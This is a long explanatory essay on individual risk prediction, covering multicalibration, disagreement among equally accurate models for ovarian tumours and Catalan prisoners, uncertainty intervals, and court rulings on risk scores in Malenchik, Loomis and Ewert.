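In Hu's example, everyone scores 80%, but the rate is 67.5% for women and 92.5% for men, so the algorithm changes their scores to those values. This creates new gaps by race. Women now score 67.5%, but the rate is 70% for Black women and 65% for white women. With a tolerance of five points, the algorithm would stop. Emily's score would be 67.5%, close to the 70% rate for people who match her on race, age and sex. But 35-year-old Black women would also score 67.5%, although their rate is 80%. To correct that, the developer would have to add combinations of race, age and sex to the collection.

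Since one correction can create a gap somewhere else, it is not obvious that the process ever ends. It does end because every correction lowers the Brier score. If the average score in a group is too low by Δ, adding Δ to everyone's score changes their average squared error by

Δ² − 2Δ × Δ = −Δ².

The Brier score for the whole population therefore falls by the group's share of the population times Δ². If every correction affects at least 1% of people and closes a gap of at least five percentage points, each one lowers the Brier score by at least 0.01 × 0.05², or 0.000025. The score can't go below zero, so a model that starts at 0.118, like the recalibrated ADNEX, needs at most 4,720 corrections.

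Multicalibration therefore does not require giving up accuracy, but it does require data. The number of people needed grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. The number of groups matters least, as going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the requirement. Halving the smallest group's share multiplies it by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that there is probably no much faster method that works for every collection.

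Two models can both be multicalibrated for the same groups and still give different risk estimates for many individuals.

### Outcomes that nobody can tell from real ones

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe multicalibration in a different way and then strengthen it. A model can generate imaginary outcomes. If it gives a patient a 20% risk, a computer assigns her the outcome with a probability of 20%. The model is outcome indistinguishable if nobody using a given set of tests can tell these outcomes from real ones. For every test in the set,

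|P(test says "real" for a real outcome) − P(test says "real" for a generated one)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance.

Their example is a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The difficulty of satisfying the board depends on what its members can see:

| What the board can use | What the model must achieve |
|---|---|
| Patient files and outcomes | Correct average score in each group |
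| Also the patients' scores | Multicalibration |
| Also the program's scores for any other patient they invent | A stronger condition |
| Also the program's code | The strongest condition |

A fairly simple model can always pass the tests at the first two levels, however complicated the true pattern of survival is. Dwork and colleagues show that, under a plausible assumption about how hard certain computations are, a model at the last two levels sometimes has to be vastly more complex than the tests it must pass. They conclude that auditors of risk tools used by courts should at least be able to run the tool on cases of their choice, because this allows much stronger tests than a list of past scores does.

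A model can pass even the strongest version and still give individuals incorrect scores. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible calculation can tell which half a patient belongs to. A model that gives everyone 50% would pass every feasible test, even though every score would be off by 50 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection will detect.

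### Reconciling two models

It is often easier to show that one of two scores is wrong than to show that a single score is right. Suppose two models score the same patients. The first gives 10% of them a score of 0.30, and the second gives those same patients 0.50. If 45% of this group go on to have the outcome, both models were wrong about the group, but the first was further off. Moving its scores from 0.30 to 0.45 lowers its Brier score by 0.10 × 0.15², or 0.00225. The two models' scores for these patients then differ by only 0.05. Moving the second model's scores to 0.45 as well would lower its Brier score by 0.00025.

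Roth and colleagues built a general procedure from this idea:

1. Find everyone for whom the two models' scores differ by more than a tolerance ε.
2. Separate the people to whom the first model gives the higher score from those to whom the second does.
3. In each of these two groups, compare both models' average scores with the outcome rate.
4. Find the error that contributes most to a model's Brier score, and correct it by shifting that model's scores in that group.
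5. Repeat until the models disagree about less than a chosen share α of people.

As long as the two models disagree by a large amount, at least one of them can be corrected. In each group their average scores differ by more than ε, so the outcome rate must differ from at least one of those averages by more than ε/2. Each correction lowers one model's Brier score by at least αε²/16, so the process must end.

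Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, estimate that getting two models with Brier scores of at most 0.1 to agree within five points on 95% of people would take about 800 rounds of correction and data on 34,000 people, ignoring constant factors. With those factors included, the guarantee in the 2023 paper allows up to 25,600 rounds, which a computer could still run easily. The data would be harder to find, because they must come from people whose records weren't used to train either model. Neither the data behind ADNEX nor the Catalan prison records include 34,000 people. The procedure may work with fewer people, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

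The amount of data needed does not depend on how many features the models use or how complicated they are. But the corrected models may be harder to explain. For example, a logistic regression that has gone through the procedure is a weighted sum plus a list of adjustments for the groups where its predictions differed from the other model's.

### What the agreement establishes

Reconciliation limits predictive multiplicity, in which models that perform about equally well overall disagree about individuals. If two models disagree about many people and there are enough data, at least one can be improved. A hospital that has enough data and is willing to change its models therefore never has to choose arbitrarily between two equally accurate ones that disagree about many people. Anyone can also challenge the result with a third model, and Roth and colleagues show that a single dataset can be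 used to settle a very large number of such challenges.

Reconciliation moves models closer to the truth on average, but it stops as soon as they agree, and their agreement does not show that the scores are true for each individual. In the rain example, two forecasters who both say 50% every day agree from the start, even if God has already decided the weather. Similarly, if neither of two models uses the further test, both may give all 1,000 women a score of 20%, although half had a risk of 5% and half a risk of 35%, and the procedure will change nothing. The error would come to light only if someone proposed a model that uses the test.

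Models that agree about 95% of patients may still give the other 5% very different scores. All of the remaining disagreement could fall on a minority that makes up 5% of the population. Roth and colleagues discuss an imaginary man called Kasey, whose score is still in dispute, and admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts, which is practical if there are few of them, or using whichever score is better for the person.

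The second suggestion works for a prisoner applying for parole, who would clearly prefer the lower score, although a possible victim might not. It works less well for a woman with an ovarian mass whose scores are 5% and 30%. The higher score may lead to a needless operation and the lower one to a missed cancer, so neither is more favourable to her.

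## How far equally accurate models disagree about one person

A hospital or prison service normally uses one model, so its staff don't see the scores that other models of similar quality would have given the same people. They cannot use the reconciliation procedure, because it needs a second model. To measure how much a score depends on the choice of model, researchers have built many models for the same task and applied them all to the same people.

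Large disagreements would make decisions hard to justify. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of someone who would be refused a loan under one model but granted it under an equally accurate one. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well but may disagree about individuals. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

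### Chance, and doubt about the score

Suppose a model gives a woman with an ovarian mass a 20% risk of malignancy. Even if exactly 20% of women with her features have a malignancy, her doctor can't tell whether she is one of them. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. It is the irreducible uncertainty in the decomposition of the Brier score, and the 20% already reflects it.

The doctor may also doubt that 20% is the right rate for women with these features. This is epistemic uncertainty. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, divide it by source:

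- Estimation uncertainty comes from the training sample. A different 1,000 patients from the same hospital would have produced slightly different weights.
- Model uncertainty comes from the researchers' choices, such as whether to use regression or decision trees, and whether to enter age as a number or in bands.
- Applicability uncertainty comes from differences between the training data and the place where doctors use the model. Another hospital may measure tumours differently, or its patients may differ in ways that the predictors don't capture.

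A confidence interval around a risk score usually covers only estimation uncertainty, which shrinks as the training sample grows. But a larger sample does not settle which algorithm to use or make one hospital's patients resemble another's.

### Training 59,400 models for the same 100 women

Barreñada and colleagues measured all three sources in one experiment. They used data from 1,122 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour in Leuven, Belgium, and set 100 aside as a fixed test group. Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors: age, the diameter of the mass, the proportion of solid tissue, CA-125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the mass had small projections with blood flow.

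They then varied how they built the model. They tried 33 modelling approaches, of which 27 were forms of logistic regression and six used random forests or boosted trees. They prepared the data in six ways, by combining two definitions of tumour size with three treatments of missing CA-125 results. They took the training patients from Leuven, Malmö or Rome. These choices gave 594 scenarios (33 × 6 × 3). For each scenario, they trained a model on each of 100 training samples, which gave 59,400 models.

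The researchers ran the experiment with samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients. No hospital had 10,000 real patients, so they drew the samples from artificial records that imitated the real ones. When they repeated the experiment with samples of 400 real patients, the overall spread of the scores was the same.

Each of the 100 women therefore had 59,400 scores at each sample size. Her 95% range is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those scores. The researchers also counted how many models were on the opposite side of the 10% surgery threshold from the majority. These are the averages over the 100 women:

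| Training patients | 95% range, sampling only | Models against the majority, sampling only | 95% range, all sources | Models against the majority, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 6% | 0.46 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 2% | 0.41 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1% | 0.39 | 11% |

The "sampling only" columns are for the preferred model trained on Leuven patients. With 10,000 patients, a doctor would see an interval about four percentage points wide and might conclude that the score was almost exact. When everything else varied too, the range averaged 39 points, and it varied between individual women from 6 to 98 points. Extra data hardly reduced this range. The average AUROC was about 0.93 in both cases, so the usual measure of performance did not show the difference.

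### How many of these models would a hospital accept?

The 59,400 models varied in quality. With 10,000 training patients, their AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. At the 10% threshold, following some of the models had a lower net benefit than operating on all 100 women. Others came from hospitals with quite different patients. The 39-point figure therefore combines disagreement between good models with errors from models that were poor or unsuited to these patients.

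Barreñada and colleagues also varied one source at a time, which helps separate these. The table shows the results with 10,000 training patients:

| What varied | Models compared | Average 95% range | Models against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample | 100 | 0.04 | 1% |
| All modelling choices | 33 | 0.18 | 5% |
| Regression choices only | 27 | 0.11 | 4% |
| Data preparation | 6 | 0.09 | 4% |
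| Hospital | 3 | 0.11 | 8% |

Modelling choices moved the scores most, but the choice of hospital changed the most decisions. With three models, any split puts a third of them in the minority, so an average minority of 8% means that one hospital's model disagreed with the other two in about a quarter of cases. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because three scores usually span less than 33 equally variable scores would.

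Differences in base rates probably explain much of the disagreement between hospitals. The share of malignant tumours in the training data was 37% for Leuven, 23% for Malmö and 50% for Rome. If the models differed only in these base rates, a woman who scored 10% under the Leuven model would score about 5% under the Malmö model, where her odds would be about half as high, and about 16% under the Rome model, where they would be 1.7 times as high. The real shift would be smaller to the extent that the hospitals' patients differ in the six recorded predictors, since the models already take those into account.

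For a woman in Leuven, an unadjusted model from Malmö is not an equally valid alternative. Recalibrating it on Leuven patients could remove much of the difference. *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy* notes that ADNEX allows the baseline risk to vary between centres for this reason. The hospital comparison shows the danger of importing a model without recalibrating it, which is a different problem from having to choose arbitrarily between good models. It is unclear which hospital's model best suited the 100 Leuven women in the test group, because 49% of them had a malignancy, a rate closer to Rome's than to that of the other Leuven patients.

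Part of the spread from data preparation may also be artificial. One of the three methods for handling missing CA-125 results filled them in using the patient's outcome, which doctors don't know before surgery. If the researchers did this for the test patients too, it would explain why some models in that comparison reached an AUROC of 0.96, while the preferred model never exceeded 0.93.

The 27 regression approaches applied to Leuven patients give the best indication of how much reasonable models disagree. All of them had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone, and their AUROCs were between 0.89 and 0.93. Their risk estimates for the same woman spanned 11 percentage points on average and 44 at most. Some of these models, though, reduced each continuous predictor to "above or below the median", which statisticians discourage. But Barreñada and colleagues used the same six predictors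 throughout, and varying them would probably have increased the disagreement.

Other studies have found the same pattern with fewer variations. *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy* reports that changing only the algorithm could lead to different treatment for the same patient, even when the models were equally useful overall. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* reports that individual predictions varied widely between models of deep vein thrombosis that performed about equally well. Barreñada and colleagues still consider such models useful for patients as a group but urge great caution when discussing a score with any one patient.

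### Seventy-eight models for Catalan prisoners

Singh and Castillo found much more agreement between models when they looked for a replacement for RisCanvi. Each model adds up whole-number points for the tool's 43 facts about a prisoner and predicts reoffending if the total passes a cut-off. They allowed no negative points, so progress in rehabilitation never raises a prisoner's total.

They first searched for the most accurate model of this kind, starting from ten random points. They then looked for models with an error rate within one percentage point of the best one found, and kept those whose errors were spread most evenly across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This left 78 models, which they tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

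On average, two models picked at random from the 78 gave the same prediction for 91% of the test group. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. Predictions differed mostly for people whose totals were close to the cut-off. The models gave considerably different weights to individual facts, so they were not near-copies of one another.

Singh and Castillo also worked out how low the agreement could have been. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree. For a given overall error rate, disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over everyone. With 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the models from the first search, average agreement could be as low as 54%.

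The real figure was far higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people. A prisoner therefore can't treat agreement among the models as proof that their prediction is right. If each model is right about 65% of people and any two make the same prediction for 91%, two models will often agree on a wrong prediction.

### Giving each prisoner the lowest score

For prisoners on whom the models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose using whichever model gives the lowest risk. The tool would then predict reoffending only if all 78 models did. They base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle of resolving doubt in favour of the accused. They describe the rule as a built-in appeal, since a prisoner would automatically get the result that a successful challenge with another model would have achieved. Each score would still come from one simple model that staff could inspect, unlike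 an average over all 78.

The cost is that the rule misses more people who reoffend. The table converts the error rates into approximate numbers for the test group, in which about 545 people reoffended and 1,336 did not:

| Method | Reoffenders missed | People wrongly predicted to reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi in its current form | 460 (84.3%) | 69 (5.2%) |
| Models from the first search, on average | 93 (17.0%) | 574 (43.0%) |
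| Lowest-risk rule | 170 (31.1%) | 371 (27.8%) |

The rule produces about 203 fewer false alarms than a typical model from the first search but misses 77 more reoffenders. It is therefore an improvement for anyone who thinks missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. *Favor rei* supports favouring the prisoner, but it does not determine how much worse one error is than the other.

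Singh and Castillo point out that the rule would miss far fewer reoffenders than the current RisCanvi tool does. It would also produce more than five times as many false alarms. The rule is lenient only compared with the other new models, and many prisoners who would not reoffend would be better off with the current tool.

The result also depends on how many models are in the pool. Adding a model can lower a prisoner's minimum score but never raise it, so a larger pool would clear more people even if nothing about them changed. The minimum is also a poor estimate of probability, because the lowest of 78 estimates scattered around a person's actual risk will usually be too low.

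### What the added reoffenders do to a probability

The training data are distorted in the opposite direction. RisCanvi counts a return to prison within five years, and when the test year began, people released between 2015 and 2018 who had not returned could still do so in that time. Singh and Castillo left these people out but included the 1,958 from the same years who had already returned. They added this group to the 8,177 people released from 2010 to 2014, of whom 44% had reoffended, which raised the share of reoffenders in the training data. They report that models trained without the added group were less accurate.

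This choice raised the base rate in the training data to about 55%, compared with 29% in the test group, so the odds of reoffending were about three times as high in the training data. The added reoffenders account for a factor of about 1.5, and the lower reoffending rate in 2019 accounts for the rest.

The 78 models give points and predictions, not probabilities. Using the training data to convert the points into probabilities would have an effect similar to balancing the data. If the odds were three times too high, a prisoner with a 10% risk would get an estimate of 25%, and one with a 50% risk would get 75%. The error might not be the same for everyone, because the added group consists only of people who returned quickly. Anyone using these probabilities would first need to recalibrate them on a complete group of releases.

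The distortion may also help explain why the lowest-risk rule did well. The models from the first search predicted reoffending for about 55% of the test group, nearly twice the share who reoffended, partly because the search gave equal weight to the error rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders, however common each group was. The lowest-risk rule reduced the share predicted to reoffend to about 40%. Raising the cut-off of a single model would also have reduced it. Singh and Castillo compared their rule with combining the models, with choosing one at random and with taking the highest risk, but not with raising the cut-off, which is simpler.

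### Why the two studies cannot be compared directly

Barreñada and colleagues compared probabilities, while Singh and Castillo compared yes-or-no predictions, so their results don't show that models agree about prisoners but not about patients. If two models give a woman scores of 12% and 50%, their estimates are far apart, but both lead to a recommendation of surgery at a 10% threshold. Scores of 9.9% and 10.1% are almost the same, but only the second leads to that recommendation.

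Even the figures for decisions use different measures. If a share x of the models disagrees with the majority about someone, two models picked at random disagree with probability about 2x(1 − x), which is between x and 2x. The 9% average disagreement between pairs of Catalan models therefore means that, on average, between 4.5% and 9% of models disagreed with the majority about a person. Measured this way, the Catalan result is much closer to the 11% for ovarian tumours than it appears from the headline figures, and about the same as or higher than the 5% from modelling choices alone.

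The two studies also produced their models in very different ways. Singh and Castillo trained all of theirs on the same people, used one type of formula and kept only models that met strict limits on error and unfairness. They did not test the effect of using another training sample, or check whether an acceptable model outside the 78 would have changed a particular prisoner's result. Barreñada and colleagues varied the sample, the algorithm and the hospital, and excluded no model for poor performance. Singh and Castillo note that earlier studies often found substantial disagreement, including on COMPAS data, and suggest that their own restrictions may have reduced disagreement among their models.

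*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found a notable gap between a random forest and a logistic regression in 5.7% of patient subgroups. The share rose to 42.4% when the researchers looked for a gap between any two of five models, although not all five met their standard for near-equal performance. A figure for disagreement is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the models compared. The ranking of subgroups by disagreement was also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.03 between two portions of the data.

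### Putting an interval around a score

Most prediction tools give a single number without indicating its uncertainty. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should make the uncertainty available too. The CRASH tool, which predicts outcomes after a traumatic brain injury, already does this. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The whole interval indicates a high risk, so the uncertainty may not affect the patient's care. An interval from 8% to 89% would suggest that the model was of little use for this patient.

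Developers can calculate such intervals for almost any model by bootstrapping:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the training patients, allowing the same patient to appear more than once.
2. Build the model again from the beginning, including any selection of predictors.
3. Repeat this hundreds of times.
4. Give the new patient's details to all the resulting models and see how much the scores vary.

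*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* applies this method to deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. A model trained on 500 people gave one patient a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. Intervals from a model trained on 40,830 people were much narrower. A good calibration curve doesn't rule out wide intervals for individuals. According to *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, a training sample of 456 produced intervals from about 0 to 1 for some individuals, although the calibration curves already looked quite stable.

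Accounting for uncertainty can also change the score. In another example from Riley and colleagues, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's formula gives him 5.1%, but the average of his bootstrap scores is 4.7%. The expected benefit of a biopsy depends on the average, so he should decide against it. The change in score is most likely to matter for people close to their threshold, the same people on whom the Catalan models disagreed.

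### How many similar patients is a score worth?

Many patients would find an interval around a probability hard to understand. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, express the same uncertainty as a number of people. They ask how many patients exactly like this one a researcher would have to observe to estimate the risk equally precisely by counting outcomes. The observed rate among N independent patients with risk p has a variance of p × (1 − p)/N. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's score gives the effective sample size:

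N* = p × (1 − p) / (variance of the score).

The variance comes from bootstrapping or, for standard regression models, from a formula. If a patient's score is 20% and its standard error is four percentage points, N* is 0.16/0.0016, or 100. The doctor could then say the estimate is effectively based on 100 similar people.

Thomassen and colleagues trained five types of model on 23,034 American heart attack patients, using the same candidate predictors to estimate the risk of death within 30 days. On 17,796 patients from other countries, all five had AUROCs of 0.82 or 0.83 and were reasonably well calibrated. Their effective sample sizes were very different:

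| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net (regression with reduced weights) | 1,930 | 59 |
| Boosted trees | 353 | 3 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 |

For a patient with a 7% risk, an effective sample size of 2,532 corresponds to a standard error of half a percentage point, and an effective sample size of 4 to one of 13 points. Barreñada and colleagues mention a possible rule that a model should give no score when the effective sample size is below 10. Under that rule, the random forest would give no score to more than three quarters of these patients. But the researchers used its default settings, so other random forests might do better.

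A large effective sample size does not show that a score is right, because the calculation assumes that the model is correct. Logistic regression can use every patient to estimate each weight, which makes its scores stable even if its formula is wrong. For some patients with very low risks, its effective sample size was larger than the whole training sample, reaching 63,125. A model that gave every patient the base rate would have an effective sample size of 23,034 for each of them, even though it would ignore all differences between them.

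Who counts as "similar" also depends on the predictors. Thomassen and colleagues imagine a patient who asks "but were any of them women?" after hearing that her score is based on people of similar age and with similar illnesses.

### Uncertainty that an interval leaves out

Bootstrap intervals and effective sample sizes account for uncertainty from the training sample and any automated steps in building the model. They don't show how an estimate would have changed if the developers had chosen another algorithm or worked at another hospital. For the tumours in Leuven, they would miss most of the spread in estimates. In *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence*, Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues describe the statistical methods for assessing uncertainty about individuals as incomplete.

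Developers can build several reasonable models and report how much they disagree about each person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends this as a way to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which it interprets as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific individuals. Such disagreement is also easy to explain: a model built with different settings or data would have given this person a different prediction.

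Recalibrating the models first might remove some of the disagreement. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, found that recalibration usually reduced disagreement in credit records when the original scores were miscalibrated, but increased it in two small datasets whose scores were already well calibrated. Such an increase is plausible with isotonic regression, which needs a lot of data, but it may not occur elsewhere, because Cavus reports no repeated splits of the data and tested no medical or criminal records.

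Riley and colleagues do not think doctors should tell every patient about the uncertainty of a score, because doing so may cause anxiety and some patients already find a single probability hard to interpret. Members of the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know about it. One member's family had heard that a relative with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, had a 70% chance of survival. The member later wondered how reliable that figure could have been and whether knowing its uncertainty would have changed the treatment.

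The same interval can also matter more to one patient than to another. Suppose a man's estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he may decide against a biopsy even if his risk is 10%. A healthy 40-year-old with the same estimate might want another test, because early treatment could add many years to his life if his risk were really 10%.

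## Individualised sentencing and group statistics in court

Many legal systems require individualised sentencing, a legal counterpart to the demand that an estimate be correct for each individual. The judge must fit the sentence to the particular crime and defendant. Defendants have argued that risk scores break this rule because a score only describes how other people with similar records behaved. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin rejected that argument but restricted what judges may do with a score. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against a prison service on a different ground, that the service had not checked whether its tools worked for Indigenous prisoners.

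Prediction is only part of individualised sentencing. Judges in Wisconsin have to weigh the gravity of the offence, the character of the offender and the need to protect the public. A probability of reoffending bears mainly on protecting the public, and a judge doesn't need a forecast to decide what punishment a burglary deserves. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a related right in US constitutional law, under which "all persons similarly situated should be treated alike". Applying that right requires deciding who counts as similar, which also raises the reference class problem.

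### Malenchik: how a sentence is served, but not how long it is

Anthony Malenchik, aged 20, pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department had assessed him with the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory-Revised), which covers ten areas of life, from criminal history to companions and leisure. His score of 41 put him in the "High Risk/Needs" category. The judge mentioned the score twice at the hearing and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended. Malenchik appealed, relying on an earlier Indiana decision in which the appeal judges wrote that scoring models undercut a judge's duty to individualise the sentence.

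In the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), all five judges disagreed with that view. They held that a score can help a judge tailor a sentence if it supplements other evidence. But a score is not an aggravating or mitigating circumstance, and it must not determine the total length of the sentence. A judge may use it to help decide how the person serves the sentence, including whether to suspend part of it, what probation conditions to set and which treatment to order. According to the LSI-R's manual, the tool was "never designed" to help establish the just penalty.

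The rule also prevents defendants from claiming a shorter sentence because of a low score. In a companion case reported by the Indiana Office of Court Services (2010), the same judges found no error in a trial court's decision to disregard the defendant's LSI-R score.

In practice, the length of a sentence is hard to separate from the way a person serves it. Suppose two people each get six years, and the judge suspends two years only for the one with the lower risk score. Their sentences have the same total length, but the person with the higher score may spend two more years in prison.

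### Loomis: a score may be considered but may not decide

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the risk assessment tool in the later dispute about racial fairness, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

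Loomis appealed on the ground of due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) sets out his three arguments:

- He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but could not check the accuracy of COMPAS because its developer kept the method secret.
- He had a right to an individualised sentence, and COMPAS uses group data.
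- COMPAS took his sex into account.

The judges rejected all three. They agreed that a sentence determined by COMPAS alone might violate the right to an individualised sentence, but saw no violation when a judge weighs the score with other evidence. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score.

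Any report that gives a sentencing judge a COMPAS score must now include written warnings, including one that scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual". Wisconsin's corrections department gives an example of how a score can mislead. A young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence.

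Loomis's judge had told him that COMPAS identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", which is the reading the warning rules out. His sentence stood because the judge later explained that he would have imposed the same one without the score.

Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. This distinction is hard to apply, because considering a score is pointless unless it sometimes changes the decision, and in those cases the sentence depended on it. Any further fact, including a score, will sway a judge who is evenly torn between probation and prison. The rule can still stop judges from letting a score override everything else, and it makes them record their other reasons.

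The argument about sex shows how little the judges knew about COMPAS. They accepted that using sex makes scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women. But the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used it. Loomis believed being male counted as a risk factor, while the state's lawyers thought the tool compared each person with others of the same sex. If the state's lawyers were right, and a score of 8 ranks a person only against their own sex, an 8 would mean a lower risk for a woman than for a man. The scores would then be miscalibrated by sex, and a judge unaware of this would overestimate women's risk.

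### Ewert: the duty to check

Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five assessment tools, including the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) and a checklist for psychopathy. Results from some of them had influenced decisions about his security level, temporary absences and parole. The developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people.

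Ewert's expert witness was the psychologist Stephen Hart, who had used the card game described earlier to criticise risk tools. Hart testified that the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous people to some degree, but he could not say whether the difference was tolerable or profound. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled that this was not enough, because Ewert had not shown that the tools' results were likely to be false.

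In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, did not have to prove that the prison service's risk assessment tools gave false results for Indigenous offenders. The law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to make sure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The service had known since 2000 of the concern that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous offenders, but had done no research to check them. To keep using the tools, it would at least have to study whether they worked differently for these offenders, and might then have to change how it used them or stop using them.

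This puts the burden of testing on the only party able to do it. A prisoner cannot produce a calibration study because he has no access to other prisoners' records.

Ewert's victory was limited. His constitutional claims failed, partly because there was no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. According to the staff summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), he would still have to apply for judicial review to challenge any particular decision. Two judges dissented on the main point. They read "information" as meaning facts such as age and criminal record, so in their view the prison service only had to record the test scores correctly.

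The government's lawyers had also argued that a score can't be accurate or inaccurate, and can only predict well or badly. The majority's reply used two ideas of accuracy. It said that the service should use scores that predict strongly, which is close to discrimination. It also said that a result is accurate if it corresponds to the risk that the person will reoffend, which is closer to calibration. A tool can meet the first standard and fail the second. The majority also recognised that scores could overestimate or underestimate risk, and that underestimates would endanger the public.

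### Three complaints that calibration answers differently

The three cases contain separate complaints that are easy to run together:

| Complaint | Where it arose | Can calibration evidence answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool uses group data | Malenchik, Loomis | No |
| Nobody has validated the tool for this group | Ewert, Loomis | Yes, with enough people from the group |
| The defendant cannot inspect the tool | Loomis, Malenchik | Only in part |

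Showing that a risk score is calibrated can't resolve the complaint that it relies on group data, because calibration is also a property of groups. Even a very large study would only give a more precise reoffending rate for people with Loomis's score.

By contrast, a study can remedy a lack of validation. In Ewert's case, researchers would compare scores with outcomes among Indigenous prisoners. The study would have to be large, since Hart discounted an existing one partly because its sample was small. It would also have to measure how many prisoners with each score reoffend. Wisconsin had not yet completed a study of COMPAS on its own population, so the judges in Loomis looked at studies from other states. Those they cited in favour of COMPAS reported figures such as 0.70, which appear to be AUROCs. Even a good AUROC from California doesn't show how many Wisconsin defendants with a score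 of 8 will reoffend.

Outsiders can test the calibration of a secret formula because they need only the scores and the outcomes, which ProPublica's journalists compared in Florida. But a calibration study can't show whether one defendant's score came from correct facts. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers printed in his report, such as the entry for twelve earlier arrests, but he could not find out how much each answer affected his score, so he could not tell which mistakes would be worth contesting. In Malenchik's case, the defence did not receive the scoring sheets before the hearing, although some LSI-R items depend on a probation officer's opinion of how much someone needs to improve.

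The judges also had trouble learning how COMPAS worked. Justice Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides about it and that "few answers were available". Over her dissent, the court had refused to accept a brief from the company that made it. Some later litigants had better access. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2021 case, *Flores v. Stanford*, in which an expert witness could examine COMPAS under strict confidentiality rules.

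### The margin of error for one offender

A group rate always has a margin of error, which experts may report in court. Dawid quotes a program for assessing violence risk that gives a likelihood "between 20 and 32 percent, with a best estimate of 26 percent". Counting outcomes among about 200 similar people would give an interval of that width. Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that the margin for a single offender is so much wider that it makes the result "virtually meaningless".

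They started from a standard formula, published by Edwin Wilson in 1927, for the 95% confidence interval around an observed proportion. If a share p of n people reoffend, the interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. When p is 50%, this simplifies to

0.5 ± z / (2 × √(n + z²)).

For 100 people, the margin is 1.96/(2 × 10.19), or about 0.10, so the interval runs from 40% to 60%. To get a margin for one offender, Hart and colleagues kept the proportion the same and set n to 1. The margin is then 1.96/(2 × 2.20), or about 0.45:

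| n | 95% interval around an estimate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 49% to 51% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 1 | 5% to 95% |

They did the same with real data from the VRAG. In the fifth of its nine risk categories, 41 of 116 offenders committed further violence, a rate of 35%. The interval was 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual.

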